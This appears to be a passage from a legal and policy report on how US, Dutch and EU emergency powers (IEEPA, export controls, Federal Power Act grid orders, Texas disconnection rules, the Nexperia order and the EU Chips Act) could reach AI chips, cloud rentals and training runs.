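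The TikTok rulings rested mainly on IEEPA's exemptions. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies and leaving users free to say what they liked. Judge Nichols thought the restrictions still indirectly regulated informational materials and personal communications, because they were meant to stop Americans from sharing content on TikTok. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on his interpretation.

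In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American hosting services and app stores. The law did not rely on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exemptions did not limit it, and the Supreme Court considered only whether it was constitutional. The Court upheld it in January 2025.

### Checking who rents the chips

Trump signed a separate order on foreign cloud customers on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It relied on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. Hackers often rent American servers briefly, so their traffic looks domestic and the trail disappears when they close the account. The order told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also let Commerce restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in countries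 with a record of abuse.

Biden's 2023 AI order added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS's proposed rule of 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required each American provider to have a written programme for identifying its customers, make its foreign resellers do the same, and tell Commerce about a reportable training run within about fifteen days.

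Under the interim thresholds in Biden's order, few foreign customers would have trained anything reportable. A model was reportable if its training used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster large enough to trigger domestic reports. At the speeds in the earlier example, the customer with 5,000 accelerators would need about nineteen months to reach that total. Commerce could have set lower thresholds, and would have needed to do so to learn much about foreign training.

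The rule would have burdened Americans too. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that a provider can tell which customers are foreign only by collecting and keeping information on all of them. It also objected that the proposal had no safe harbour, a standard that protects companies from penalties if they meet it. The first objection is hard to answer because IEEPA covers only foreign interests, and a company cannot know whether an account involves one until it checks.

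Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not final. Trump removed the main basis for the reporting duty when he revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but he left his own 2021 order in place. In June 2026, two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would be much less useful if providers already had to report.

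### Remote access and export law

Chinese companies got around the ban on buying advanced chips by renting access to them over the internet from new data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other neighbouring countries. This appeared lawful because the US Commerce Department had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer.

The Remote Access Security Act would change that by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips and penalise violations. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that officials would first have to determine that the use could pose a "serious risk"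 to national security or foreign policy. They would not need a declared emergency or an annual renewal, or have to avoid the exemption for information. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

The US Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 under export-control law, not the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure for chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. A data centre that later changes its use to provide this much access also needs a licence. Sites that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

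WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law supports all of this, since Commerce had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. Officials also maintain that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expresses open disbelief at that claim, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing as a service.

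Congress might settle the matter in the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the bill, and that one candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate of tighter controls who saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

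### Foreign power equipment

On 26 August 2026 Trump declared his most recent emergency in this field, over foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system (large power stations and high-voltage lines). He cited the growing dependence of AI, data centres and defence production on reliable power. He issued a similar order in 2020, which Biden suspended the following January.

The order lets the Department of Energy prohibit the purchase, import or installation of such equipment. The department must first find that the equipment is linked to a "covered foreign entity" and that the transaction carries a risk such as sabotage, cyber intrusion or disruption of supply. National Law Review (2026) lists transformers, grid batteries, backup generators, control systems and the uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure, along with their software and remote maintenance. The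 order excludes local distribution networks, but large data centres often connect to transmission lines.

Officials can also set conditions for equipment already in place. According to Mondaq (2026), they could require an owner to monitor, isolate, replace or remove it, though they must consider reliability and whether replacements exist. The department's rules are due by 24 December 2026.

An order of this kind could affect a cluster whose only foreign connection is a transformer. The 150-megawatt site in the earlier example needs at least one large transformer, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. If the department rejected the transformer just before the site opened, each month of delay would cost the cloud company about $144 million in rent. A president who wanted to use the order as a pretext would still need the two findings about the transformer, and a court could ask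 for the evidence behind them.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

The Supreme Court had rarely interpreted the verbs that define the president's powers under IEEPA until Trump used one of them, "regulate", to impose tariffs. In 2025 he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and set duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. Total duties on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The government argued that the power to "regulate" importation included the power to tax it.

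On 20 February 2026 the Court rejected, by six votes to three, the argument that IEEPA lets the president set tariffs. Roberts gave several reasons. Congress uses words such as "duty" when it lets a president set tariffs, and usually caps their size or duration, but IEEPA mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. And no president had found a tariff power in the act in almost fifty years.

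The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the doctrine did not have a majority. Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, thought it should not apply to foreign affairs.

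Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. In foreign affairs, he said only that it applied to tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress in peacetime. He left open whether it applied to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs", which would include a ban on foreign cloud customers. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

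The ruling leaves the power to prohibit largely intact. Roberts described the nine verbs as distinct actions for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave blocking imports as an example. A ban on renting accelerators to a particular foreign company is close to these uses. If officials instead allowed the rental but made the cloud company pay the Treasury 20 per cent of the price, they would probably be imposing a tax, which the ruling does not allow.

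"Direct" and "compel" are harder to judge. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made American banks hand over Iranian assets, a fairly simple use of those verbs on foreign property. The same decision held that IEEPA did not let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although the Court upheld the suspension on other grounds. An official who ordered an AI developer to retrain a model, or to supply it to an allied government, would be demanding new work from an American company. After the tariff case, judges would probably want much clearer statutory language for that.

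A company with a valid legal challenge to an emergency order may still have to wait for relief. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but put their decisions on hold, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The TikTok and WeChat plaintiffs got relief within weeks, partly because they could show that people would lose a means of speech. An AI developer could expect quicker protection from an order that shut down a public chatbot than from one that only raised costs.

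### A foreign firm renting American accelerators

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer rents 5,000 accelerators in Ohio from a cloud company. The rental contract is property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the 2015 and 2019 emergency declarations already describe threats from abroad. Officials could order the cloud company to end the rental, and it would almost certainly comply.

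The November rule does not seem to cover this customer, because chips that have never left the United States have not been exported. Latham & Watkins (2026) reads the Remote Access Security Act as extending to remote use of controlled items inside the country. Until a law like it passes, IEEPA is the more obvious tool for an American site.

The customer could claim the exemption for information, but the Treasury reads it as protecting only finished works, and a training run makes something new. The customer would have a better argument if officials let the run end and then blocked the download of the weights, which are a finished file of numbers. The November rule removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and with it a possible reason for denying them the exemption. No court has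 decided whether weights are informational materials.

A foreign company operating abroad has few constitutional rights to assert, but its American users can assert their own. If the 5,000 accelerators were running a chatbot for people in the United States, the case would be much more like TikTok. Either way, the chips would return to the pool rented by the hour, and officials would need the Defense Production Act to run their own work on them.

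### An American developer with foreign investors

Leading American developers have raised money from foreign investors, including Japan's SoftBank and funds in the Gulf and Singapore. The words "any interest" might seem to let a president control everything these developers own.

The best authority for that view is a 2002 federal appeals court ruling against the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen in December 2001. The charity was incorporated in Illinois and argued that it was therefore a US citizen with domestic property. The court reasoned that a foreign interest depends on who benefits from the property, not who holds legal title. The charity held its money for use abroad, so foreigners had an interest in it.

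An ordinary shareholder is in a different position because, under American law, a company's assets belong to the company, not its investors. In its sanctions practice, the Treasury also automatically treats a company's property as blocked only if blocked persons own at least half of the company. A fund in Abu Dhabi with 8 per cent of an AI developer clearly has an interest in the developer's shares, but probably none in any particular accelerator or in the model weights.

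The president could still harm the developer through the fund's shares. If he found that the fund itself posed a threat, he could freeze its stake and block further payments from it. The developer in the example pays $3.84 million a day for its 80,000 accelerators, so blocking a $1 billion payment would deprive it of the money for about 260 days of computing. That might prevent the developer's next run, though it would not stop a ninety-day run already under way.

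### A purely domestic training run

If the developer, the cloud company, the landlord and all their investors are American, IEEPA should not apply, because no foreign national has an interest in the training run and Congress excluded purely domestic transactions in 1977. The declared threat would also need a substantial source abroad, which is hard to show if officials fear what an American company's own model might do. They could cite the risk that foreign spies will steal the model's weights, but stopping the training would be an odd way to address that risk.

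However, very little in the industry is purely domestic. A foreign bank may have made a loan secured by the chips, engineers from India or Canada may hold stock options, and foreign customers may have paid in advance for the finished model. Read literally, "any interest" could cover each of these, and an official looking for a foreign interest would find at least one.

A court that accepted such a slight foreign connection would give the president power over most large American companies through his own declaration. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would surely object, and Kagan's group could reach the same answer from the limits Congress wrote into the statute. Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs would be a poor fit for an order that was really about domestic activity. The government would do better to act only on the foreign connection, for example by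 freezing the bank's loan or the customer's prepayment. The training run could then continue if the developer found other money.

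## Emergency electricity orders and data centres

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary issue emergency orders about electricity without finding any foreign connection, so an order could affect even a training run with no foreign investor, lender or customer. Congress passed the section in 1935 with wartime shortages and droughts in mind. In January 2026 the Energy Department began applying it to data centres' backup generators.

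### What section 202(c) allows

The energy secretary can act during a war or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, power stations, transmission lines, fuel or water, or "other causes". According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, he can do this on his own initiative, without notice or a hearing. He can require temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency. He usually addresses the order to a grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region.

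An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it as often as he thinks necessary. Congress added this limit in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. A power station that breaks pollution rules to comply with an order is not liable. The Act also protects a company that obeyed an order a court later set aside.

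The department issued 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the past two years. Several recent orders have kept power stations open past their retirement dates. The first, in May 2025, covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. The D.C. Circuit struck it down on 11 September 2026. The court defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". The department must also find that the responsible state has not acted and will not act in time. A possible shortfall of unknown size and date did not qualify, and neither did a risk that might arise within five years.

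The ruling came almost sixteen months after the order, which had long since expired. On 14 November the department ordered the plant to stay available until February 2027. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the owner had by then spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

### Ordering data centres onto their own generators

Large data centres keep diesel generators or batteries in case the grid fails. The department estimates that the country has more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation, including generators at factories and shops. Before a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would make this capacity available to them. Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm* noted that data centres do not normally send power to the grid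 and that it was unclear how the plan would work at short notice. Data centres can help without sending power to the grid, because running on their own generators leaves more grid power for other users.

Wright issued the first order to the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, on 25 January. The next day he issued one to PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. He later gave similar powers to the Southwest Power Pool, which covers 14 states, for a heatwave in July and August.

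The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued to PJM on 18 May, shows how these orders work:

- PJM could direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generation only as a last resort, either just before or during a level 3 alert, the stage at which utilities start rolling blackouts.
- The order did not apply to generators serving critical needs, such as those at hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres and water plants.
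- PJM had to tell the department within a day which generators it had called on.
- The order expired after three days unless PJM asked for a renewal.

The order did not set an amount of backup power or a minimum customer size. In its request for the order that followed on 30 June, PJM defined large customers as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

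The October order attracted more public attention, partly because the grid is normally under less strain in autumn. Wright signed it on 12 October to cover 13 to 16 October. Warm weather had coincided with maintenance, and 61,591 MW of generation was out of service. PJM forecast that on 14 October it would be only 900 MW above its minimum reserve, according to Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026). The order let PJM run some power stations beyond their permit limits and, as a last resort, direct large customers to switch to backup generation.

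PJM never used the second power. The blogger kilovar1959 pointed out in *The October Tell* that the 900 MW was a margin above the required reserve, not all of PJM's spare capacity. Demand peaked at about 108,000 MW, and PJM stayed at the lowest of the three alert levels. It relied on customers it pays to cut their use, and called on them on 13 and 14 October. Souder (2026), who directs PJM's system operations, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that this was the department's ninth such order of the year and that PJM had not yet called on any backup generators. The orders to PJM therefore had no effect on computing.

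Backup generation ran in Florida during a cold spell in February, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The Orlando utility's request covered 55 MW, less than half of what the hypothetical 150 MW cluster uses. It isn't clear whether any of the generators belonged to data centres.

If PJM had used its authority, the effect on computing would have depended on how much backup each site had. PJM has about 11,000 MW of data-centre load, so moving all of it to backup would have freed about a tenth of the October peak. If the invented cluster had generators for its full load, the training run would have continued on diesel until the fuel ran out. With only 60 MW of backup, it could have powered 40,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. The May order required the generators to run but set no limit on what a site could draw from the grid, so the other 60,000 could probably have stayed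 on grid power until blackouts reached them. The cloud company might also have claimed the exemption for critical needs, since it rents capacity to hospitals.

### The Texas disconnection law

Texas has a more direct way to cut off a data centre. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers of 75 MW or more on the high-voltage network. If such a customer connects after 31 December 2025, its utility must be able to cut its power when ERCOT orders blackouts. Some critical industrial and natural gas sites are exempt. After trying most of its other tools, ERCOT can also tell a large customer with substantial backup generation to start it or use less electricity. The law also sets up a programme that pays customers who volunteer to cut their use.

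Under the Texas law, the utility could switch off the hypothetical cluster even if the cluster had no generators, which the federal orders did not allow PJM to do. But the utility could do so only in a grid emergency, and the power would come back when the emergency ended. Texas could make this rule because states regulate the service that utilities sell to their customers.

PJM had proposed a similar arrangement, which would let new large customers connect without bringing their own power supply if they agreed to be cut off as an emergency approached. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, rejected the plan on 9 October. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* quotes FERC's view that the plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates". Three days later Wright gave PJM emergency authority over many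 of the same customers, but only for four days.

### Stopping new connections

In mid-2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud and AI companies use. Her stated reason was that New Yorkers should not have to pay for power lines built for customers who might never arrive.

Her concern was reasonable, because developers often ask several utilities to serve the same project. In Ohio, they had requested more than 30,000 MW from one utility. Requests fell to about 13,000 MW once customers had to pay for formal studies, and they signed contracts for only 5,642 MW, according to War on the Rocks. The Ohio figures suggest that a deposit can remove many speculative requests without a ban.

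A moratorium does nothing to a cluster that is already running:

| Measure | A training run in progress | A data centre waiting to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order on backup generators | Continues if the site's generators can carry it | No effect |
| Texas disconnection law | Stops until power returns, unless the site can supply itself | Must accept possible disconnection in order to connect |
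| New York moratorium | No effect | Waits, or moves to another state |

The moratorium could still matter more to AI development over several years, because a blackout interrupts a developer's work for hours, while a missing site could keep it from deploying a whole generation of chips. But a one-year pause in one state mostly moves construction elsewhere, and the PJM region alone had 48,500 MW of data centres planned.

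### The Defense Production Act and the grid

In April 2026 President Trump made two findings under the DPA. He found that the country's constrained grid was a growing threat to national defence, and that grid equipment and its supply chains were essential to national defence. He also found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects that defence needed. These findings match the test in Title III, the part of the Act that funds new supply. They make loans and purchases possible, for example for a transformer factory, but do not give anyone's order priority or require data centres to do anything.

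Trump's September 2026 order on Defense Production Act delegations is closer to a power of command. According to Mondaq, it gives the Energy and Interior secretaries independent authority, alongside the Commerce Secretary, to use some of the Act's powers over energy production, construction, distribution and use. It also sets up a process to settle disputes between the two departments. Under President Obama's 2012 order, Energy decided whether equipment was critical to the energy supply, but Commerce held the power to direct it and had to make a further finding.

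The Energy Department could now probably move faster to give a power station priority for scarce equipment, which could help or hurt a data centre. If the invented cluster and a utility had both ordered a large transformer from the same factory, a priority rating on the utility's order would put it first, and the cloud company's site might open months late. If the rating went to a power station built to serve the cluster, the site might open sooner. The August order on foreign power equipment could also delay a site by blocking a purchase.

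The Act calls energy a "strategic and critical material", but Congress specified that this label gives the president no new power to allocate electricity. An official who wanted to ration electricity would therefore have to find the authority elsewhere in the Act. The order's reference to energy "use" does not supply it, because a president can delegate only powers that Congress has given him.

### What a power cut does to a training run

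Developers save checkpoints of a training run at regular intervals, each containing the weights and the other numbers needed to continue from that point. They do this mainly because chips fail often in a large cluster, but checkpoints also reduce the work lost in a power cut.

Suppose the developer in the invented example saves a checkpoint every hour and needs three hours to restart. If the utility cuts the power for four hours without warning, the developer loses on average half an hour of unsaved work, four hours without power and three hours of restarting. Those 7.5 hours of a ninety-day run cost about $1.2 million in rent for the developer's 80,000 accelerators. With a warning, engineers could save a checkpoint first and lose almost no finished work.

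A cut lasting the full four days of the October order would delay the model by just over four days and cost nearly $16 million. The loss could be larger, since a sudden loss of power and cooling can damage equipment, and a cluster of this size rarely restarts with every chip working. The developer would still have the checkpoint, so it could wait for the power to return, or copy the file to another site and continue there if it could find enough accelerators. An official who wanted to end the run would have to keep the power off indefinitely and stop the developer from moving the run elsewhere.

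### Why grid law is a weak basis for controlling AI

If the Energy Secretary wanted to stop a training run because he thought the model was dangerous, he would first have to show that there was an emergency. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an emergency means a risk to the grid, and a dangerous model on a well-supplied grid poses no such risk. He could cite the words "other causes", but the same judges would probably read them as other causes of an electricity problem.

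He could try to use a real shortage as a pretext. But a 150 MW cluster is a small part of a grid that serves 108,000 MW, so he would need to explain why he had picked that site over others nearby. Grid operators also publish their forecasts, which would make a false shortage fairly easy to expose.

The statute's list of remedies is another obstacle. The secretary can order generation, delivery, interchange and transmission, and none of these plainly includes ordering a customer to stop using electricity. His best textual argument is that power over delivery includes deciding where electricity does not go. A war would strengthen this argument, because in wartime he does not have to find a shortage. But FERC's October decision suggests how strongly federal electricity law leaves it to the states to choose which customers to cut off. A court would want clear statutory language before it let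 a federal official single out one customer to be cut off.

A state that used its disconnection law to respond to a worrying test result would face similar objections. Texas officials can cut off a large customer when ERCOT is ordering blackouts, and a test result would not meet that condition.

A weak order could still work for a while. The utility would have little reason to resist, because the Act protects it if it complies, even if a court later rules against the department. The first Campbell order expired long before the judges struck it down, and the department has kept issuing new ones. A developer whose power was off would ask for emergency relief at once and could probably show more immediate harm than Michigan could. If a judge took 17 days, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case, the developer would lose almost a fifth of its ninety-day schedule.

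## The Dutch order over chipmaker Nexperia, and emergency powers in Europe and China

A company with foreign owners can be much harder to control than an American utility. In 2025 the Dutch government applied a very broadly worded law to Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and the company's Chinese factories stopped taking instructions from head office.

Nexperia was once part of Philips. It makes cheap, simple chips that operate parts such as lights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, and a modern car can need hundreds of them, according to Associated Press (2025). Nexperia (2026) says it ships more than 110 billion products a year. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

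### Why the minister intervened

Nexperia's Chinese ownership had worried Western governments for years. Britain forced the company to sell a chip plant in Newport, Wales, and Germany kept it out of its subsidy schemes. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. Nexperia had been discussing security concerns with the Dutch economics ministry since late 2023.

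Economics minister Vincent Karremans gave parliament an official timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025). On 18 September, his ministry received the first reports that money, technology and intellectual property were moving out of Nexperia to a foreign company controlled by Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech. The ministry also heard of advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved. Karremans issued his order on 30 September.

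Zhang denies the allegations and is demanding €8 billion from the Dutch state, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The order came one day after the new American rule, so many suspected Washington was behind it. Jacobs, in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*, reports that American officials had warned the Dutch of further escalation unless Zhang left. The Dutch government denies acting under pressure. Both accounts may be partly right, because a Dutch court later found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions.

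### What the order let him block

Karremans relied on the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had ever invoked. The original text is in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the official gazette. It lets a minister order the holder of goods to:

- make no changes to them, to where they are or to how the holder uses them, without written permission;
- make particular changes;
- not use them up or process them without permission;
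- maintain them properly.

"Goods" includes land, buildings and intangible property, and a minister can require compliance at a place outside the Netherlands. The 1952 text was written for war, the threat of war and related circumstances. Parliament has since amended it to let ministers act in preparation for emergencies, so Karremans did not have to show that one had begun.

The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister could have company decisions "blocked or reversed" if they might harm Nexperia, its future in Europe or the supply of its chips. A later letter to parliament, Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische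 Zaken* (2025), says that the order was not a takeover and that the state had only a supervisory role. Normal production and exports were supposed to continue.

The order let Karremans veto management decisions, but it did not give him chips or priority access to them. A veto was a sensible choice because his stated aim was to keep production in Europe, and it meant the ministry did not have to run a chip company.

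If the invented cluster of 100,000 accelerators were in the Netherlands, a minister could probably use the 1952 Act to forbid the cloud company to ship the chips abroad. He could also try to forbid the AI developer to copy its weights to another country, since the weights are intangible property. He might be able to dictate what the chips compute, because the Act covers the way goods are used. The Act can also compel employees to work, whereas an American priority rating does not cover employment. If a company disobeys, officials can do the work with its equipment, and its staff must help them or risk up to two years in prison. The state must compensate owners for damage that an order causes. No Dutch court has ruled on how far these powers extend.

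### The court and the chief executive

On 1 October, the day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the firm. The judges provisionally suspended Zhang on 2 October. After hearings on 6 and 7 October, they confirmed the suspension, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

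The state joined the case as an interested party, but the judges applied ordinary company law. In February 2026 they ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place. According to the court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the minister's order played no role in the ruling, and Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

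The court probably did more than the minister to change who ran Nexperia. The minister's veto could stop a bad decision only if officials heard of it in time, and it could not make a hostile chief executive cooperate. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the Volt party asked whether the Act would have been enough without the court. The member understood the need to intervene but thought Karremans had done it messily. Jacobs wrongly reported that Wingtech regained control when the minister later suspended his order, but the court's measures remained in place.

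### China's export ban and the carmakers

On 4 October China required export licences for everything that Nexperia's Chinese sites shipped. The Dutch order was still secret, but Karremans had told Beijing about it on or just after 30 September. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), he accepted that his order was part of the reason for the licence requirement.

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to Asia, where workers cut, package and test the chips. About 70 per cent are packaged in China, according to press reports. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines worked normally, but they could not replace China's output, and licences came slowly. Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Nissan cut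 output at two factories.

Talks between Washington and Beijing eased the shortage. Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, and on 1 November the two governments announced that Nexperia's exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called China's steps "a show of goodwill". He still required Nexperia to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. The order could last at most one year, so it should have expired by October 2026.

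Karremans has said that he would do the same again. He argues that Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared if he had not acted. Outsiders cannot easily check this because much of the evidence is confidential, though the court's findings make it plausible. The harm is clearer, since the order was meant to protect the supply of chips but led to a shortage that was stopping car plants within weeks.

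### What control of the parent did not secure

Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to its Chinese packaging plant that autumn. It accused the managers there of refusing to pay, ignoring instructions, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating the corporate seals. A company in China makes a contract binding by stamping it with its seal, so whoever holds the seal can act for the company. The Chinese unit blamed head office for interrupting its production.

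| Part of the business | Control on paper | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European wafer plants | Court-appointed director and remaining managers | Still producing |
| Packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines | The same | Still producing |
| Subsidiaries in China | Nexperia owns 99 to 100 per cent of four of them | Operate separately from head office |
| Wingtech's shares in Nexperia | Administrator casts the votes | Wingtech still owns them |

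Dutch control of the parent company did not extend to the chips packaged in China, the managers there, or the subsidiaries' money. It also failed to preserve the mutual dependence between Europe's wafer plants and China's packaging plants, which Karremans had argued made Europe safer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that Nexperia China has been approving local wafer suppliers. If it succeeds, it will no longer need the European plants.

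In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, so even an agreed division of the company would need that court's consent. Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. Nexperia has filed a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech and the Chinese units built a competing supply chain, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

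Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that on 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China and not to enforce a Chinese court's order, or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. The next day Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* reported that the court-appointed director and the administrator were looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake.

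Nexperia's European side has survived the split from its Chinese arm. Nexperia's revenue grew again in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026). Carmakers had found ways around the chip shortage by March, the law firm CMS wrote in *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). Wingtech's revenue, by contrast, fell 93 per cent in the first nine months of the year.

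A government that took over the parent of an international cloud company could have the same problem. It would control the clusters on its own territory, but local managers, courts and police would control those abroad. Respirators that 3M made in China reached the United States in 2020 because the company and Beijing both allowed it, whereas Wingtech and Beijing both opposed the Dutch intervention.

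### The EU Chips Act

When Nexperia's exports stopped, the European Union already had a law for chip shortages, the Chips Act of 2023. Under the act, a semiconductor crisis exists when serious disruption causes significant shortages, and those shortages keep critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products, with serious harm to society, the economy or security. The European Commission assesses the evidence and can propose a crisis stage. The Council, which represents the member governments, then decides by qualified majority whether to activate it, for up to twelve months at a time.

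Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can require chip companies to report their production capacity and current disruptions. It can also buy on behalf of member states that ask it to, and it can impose priority-rated orders at a fair and reasonable price. Like American priority orders, these take precedence over a company's other orders. A company can ask for a review if it lacks the capacity or would suffer particular hardship, and it is not liable to the customers it delays. If it refuses an order without good reason, the Commission can impose a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each working day, which would be up to €150,000 a day for a company that sells €10 million of chips a day.

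These orders bind far fewer companies than American ratings do. They apply mainly to new plants that the Commission has given a special status, and to companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. ESMC, a TSMC-led joint venture in Dresden, promised to accept them when Germany gave it €5 billion. The Commission can also impose an order on a chip company in Europe that is already subject to another country's priority order, if that order seriously affects Europe's critical sectors. An American rating on a chipmaker's European plant could therefore lead to a competing European order.

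The Council did not declare a crisis over Nexperia, and the Act would have helped little if it had. Germany had kept the company out of its subsidy schemes, so Nexperia had probably never agreed to take priority orders. Wafers were also plentiful, and the shortage was in packaging in China. The Act's list of critical sectors includes transport but does not name car manufacturing, so idle car plants alone might not have met the second condition.

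Digital infrastructure is on that list, so a European cloud company could benefit from a priority order for chips in its servers. The Act covers only semiconductors and the materials and intermediate products that go into them, so it gives nobody a claim on the cloud company's computing time. Priority orders would bring in few accelerators, since European plants don't make many of the most advanced chips and ESMC's plant is designed for older kinds. The Dutch government supports a revised law, known as Chips Act 2.0. The 2023 rules apply until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a revision.

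### The EU's general emergency law

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act covers most other goods and services, and has applied since 29 May 2026. The EU wrote it after member states closed borders and hoarded medical supplies during the pandemic. The Council can declare an emergency for up to six months and list the goods and services relevant to it. The Commission can then ask companies about their stocks and capacity, and they must answer or explain why they have not.

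The Commission can also send a company a priority-rated request, which the company may decline. If it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other work or risk a fine. It is then protected from customers' claims under the contract law of EU countries. The Commission's first draft, in 2022, would have let it force companies to accept, but governments and businesses objected, and the final text made acceptance voluntary.

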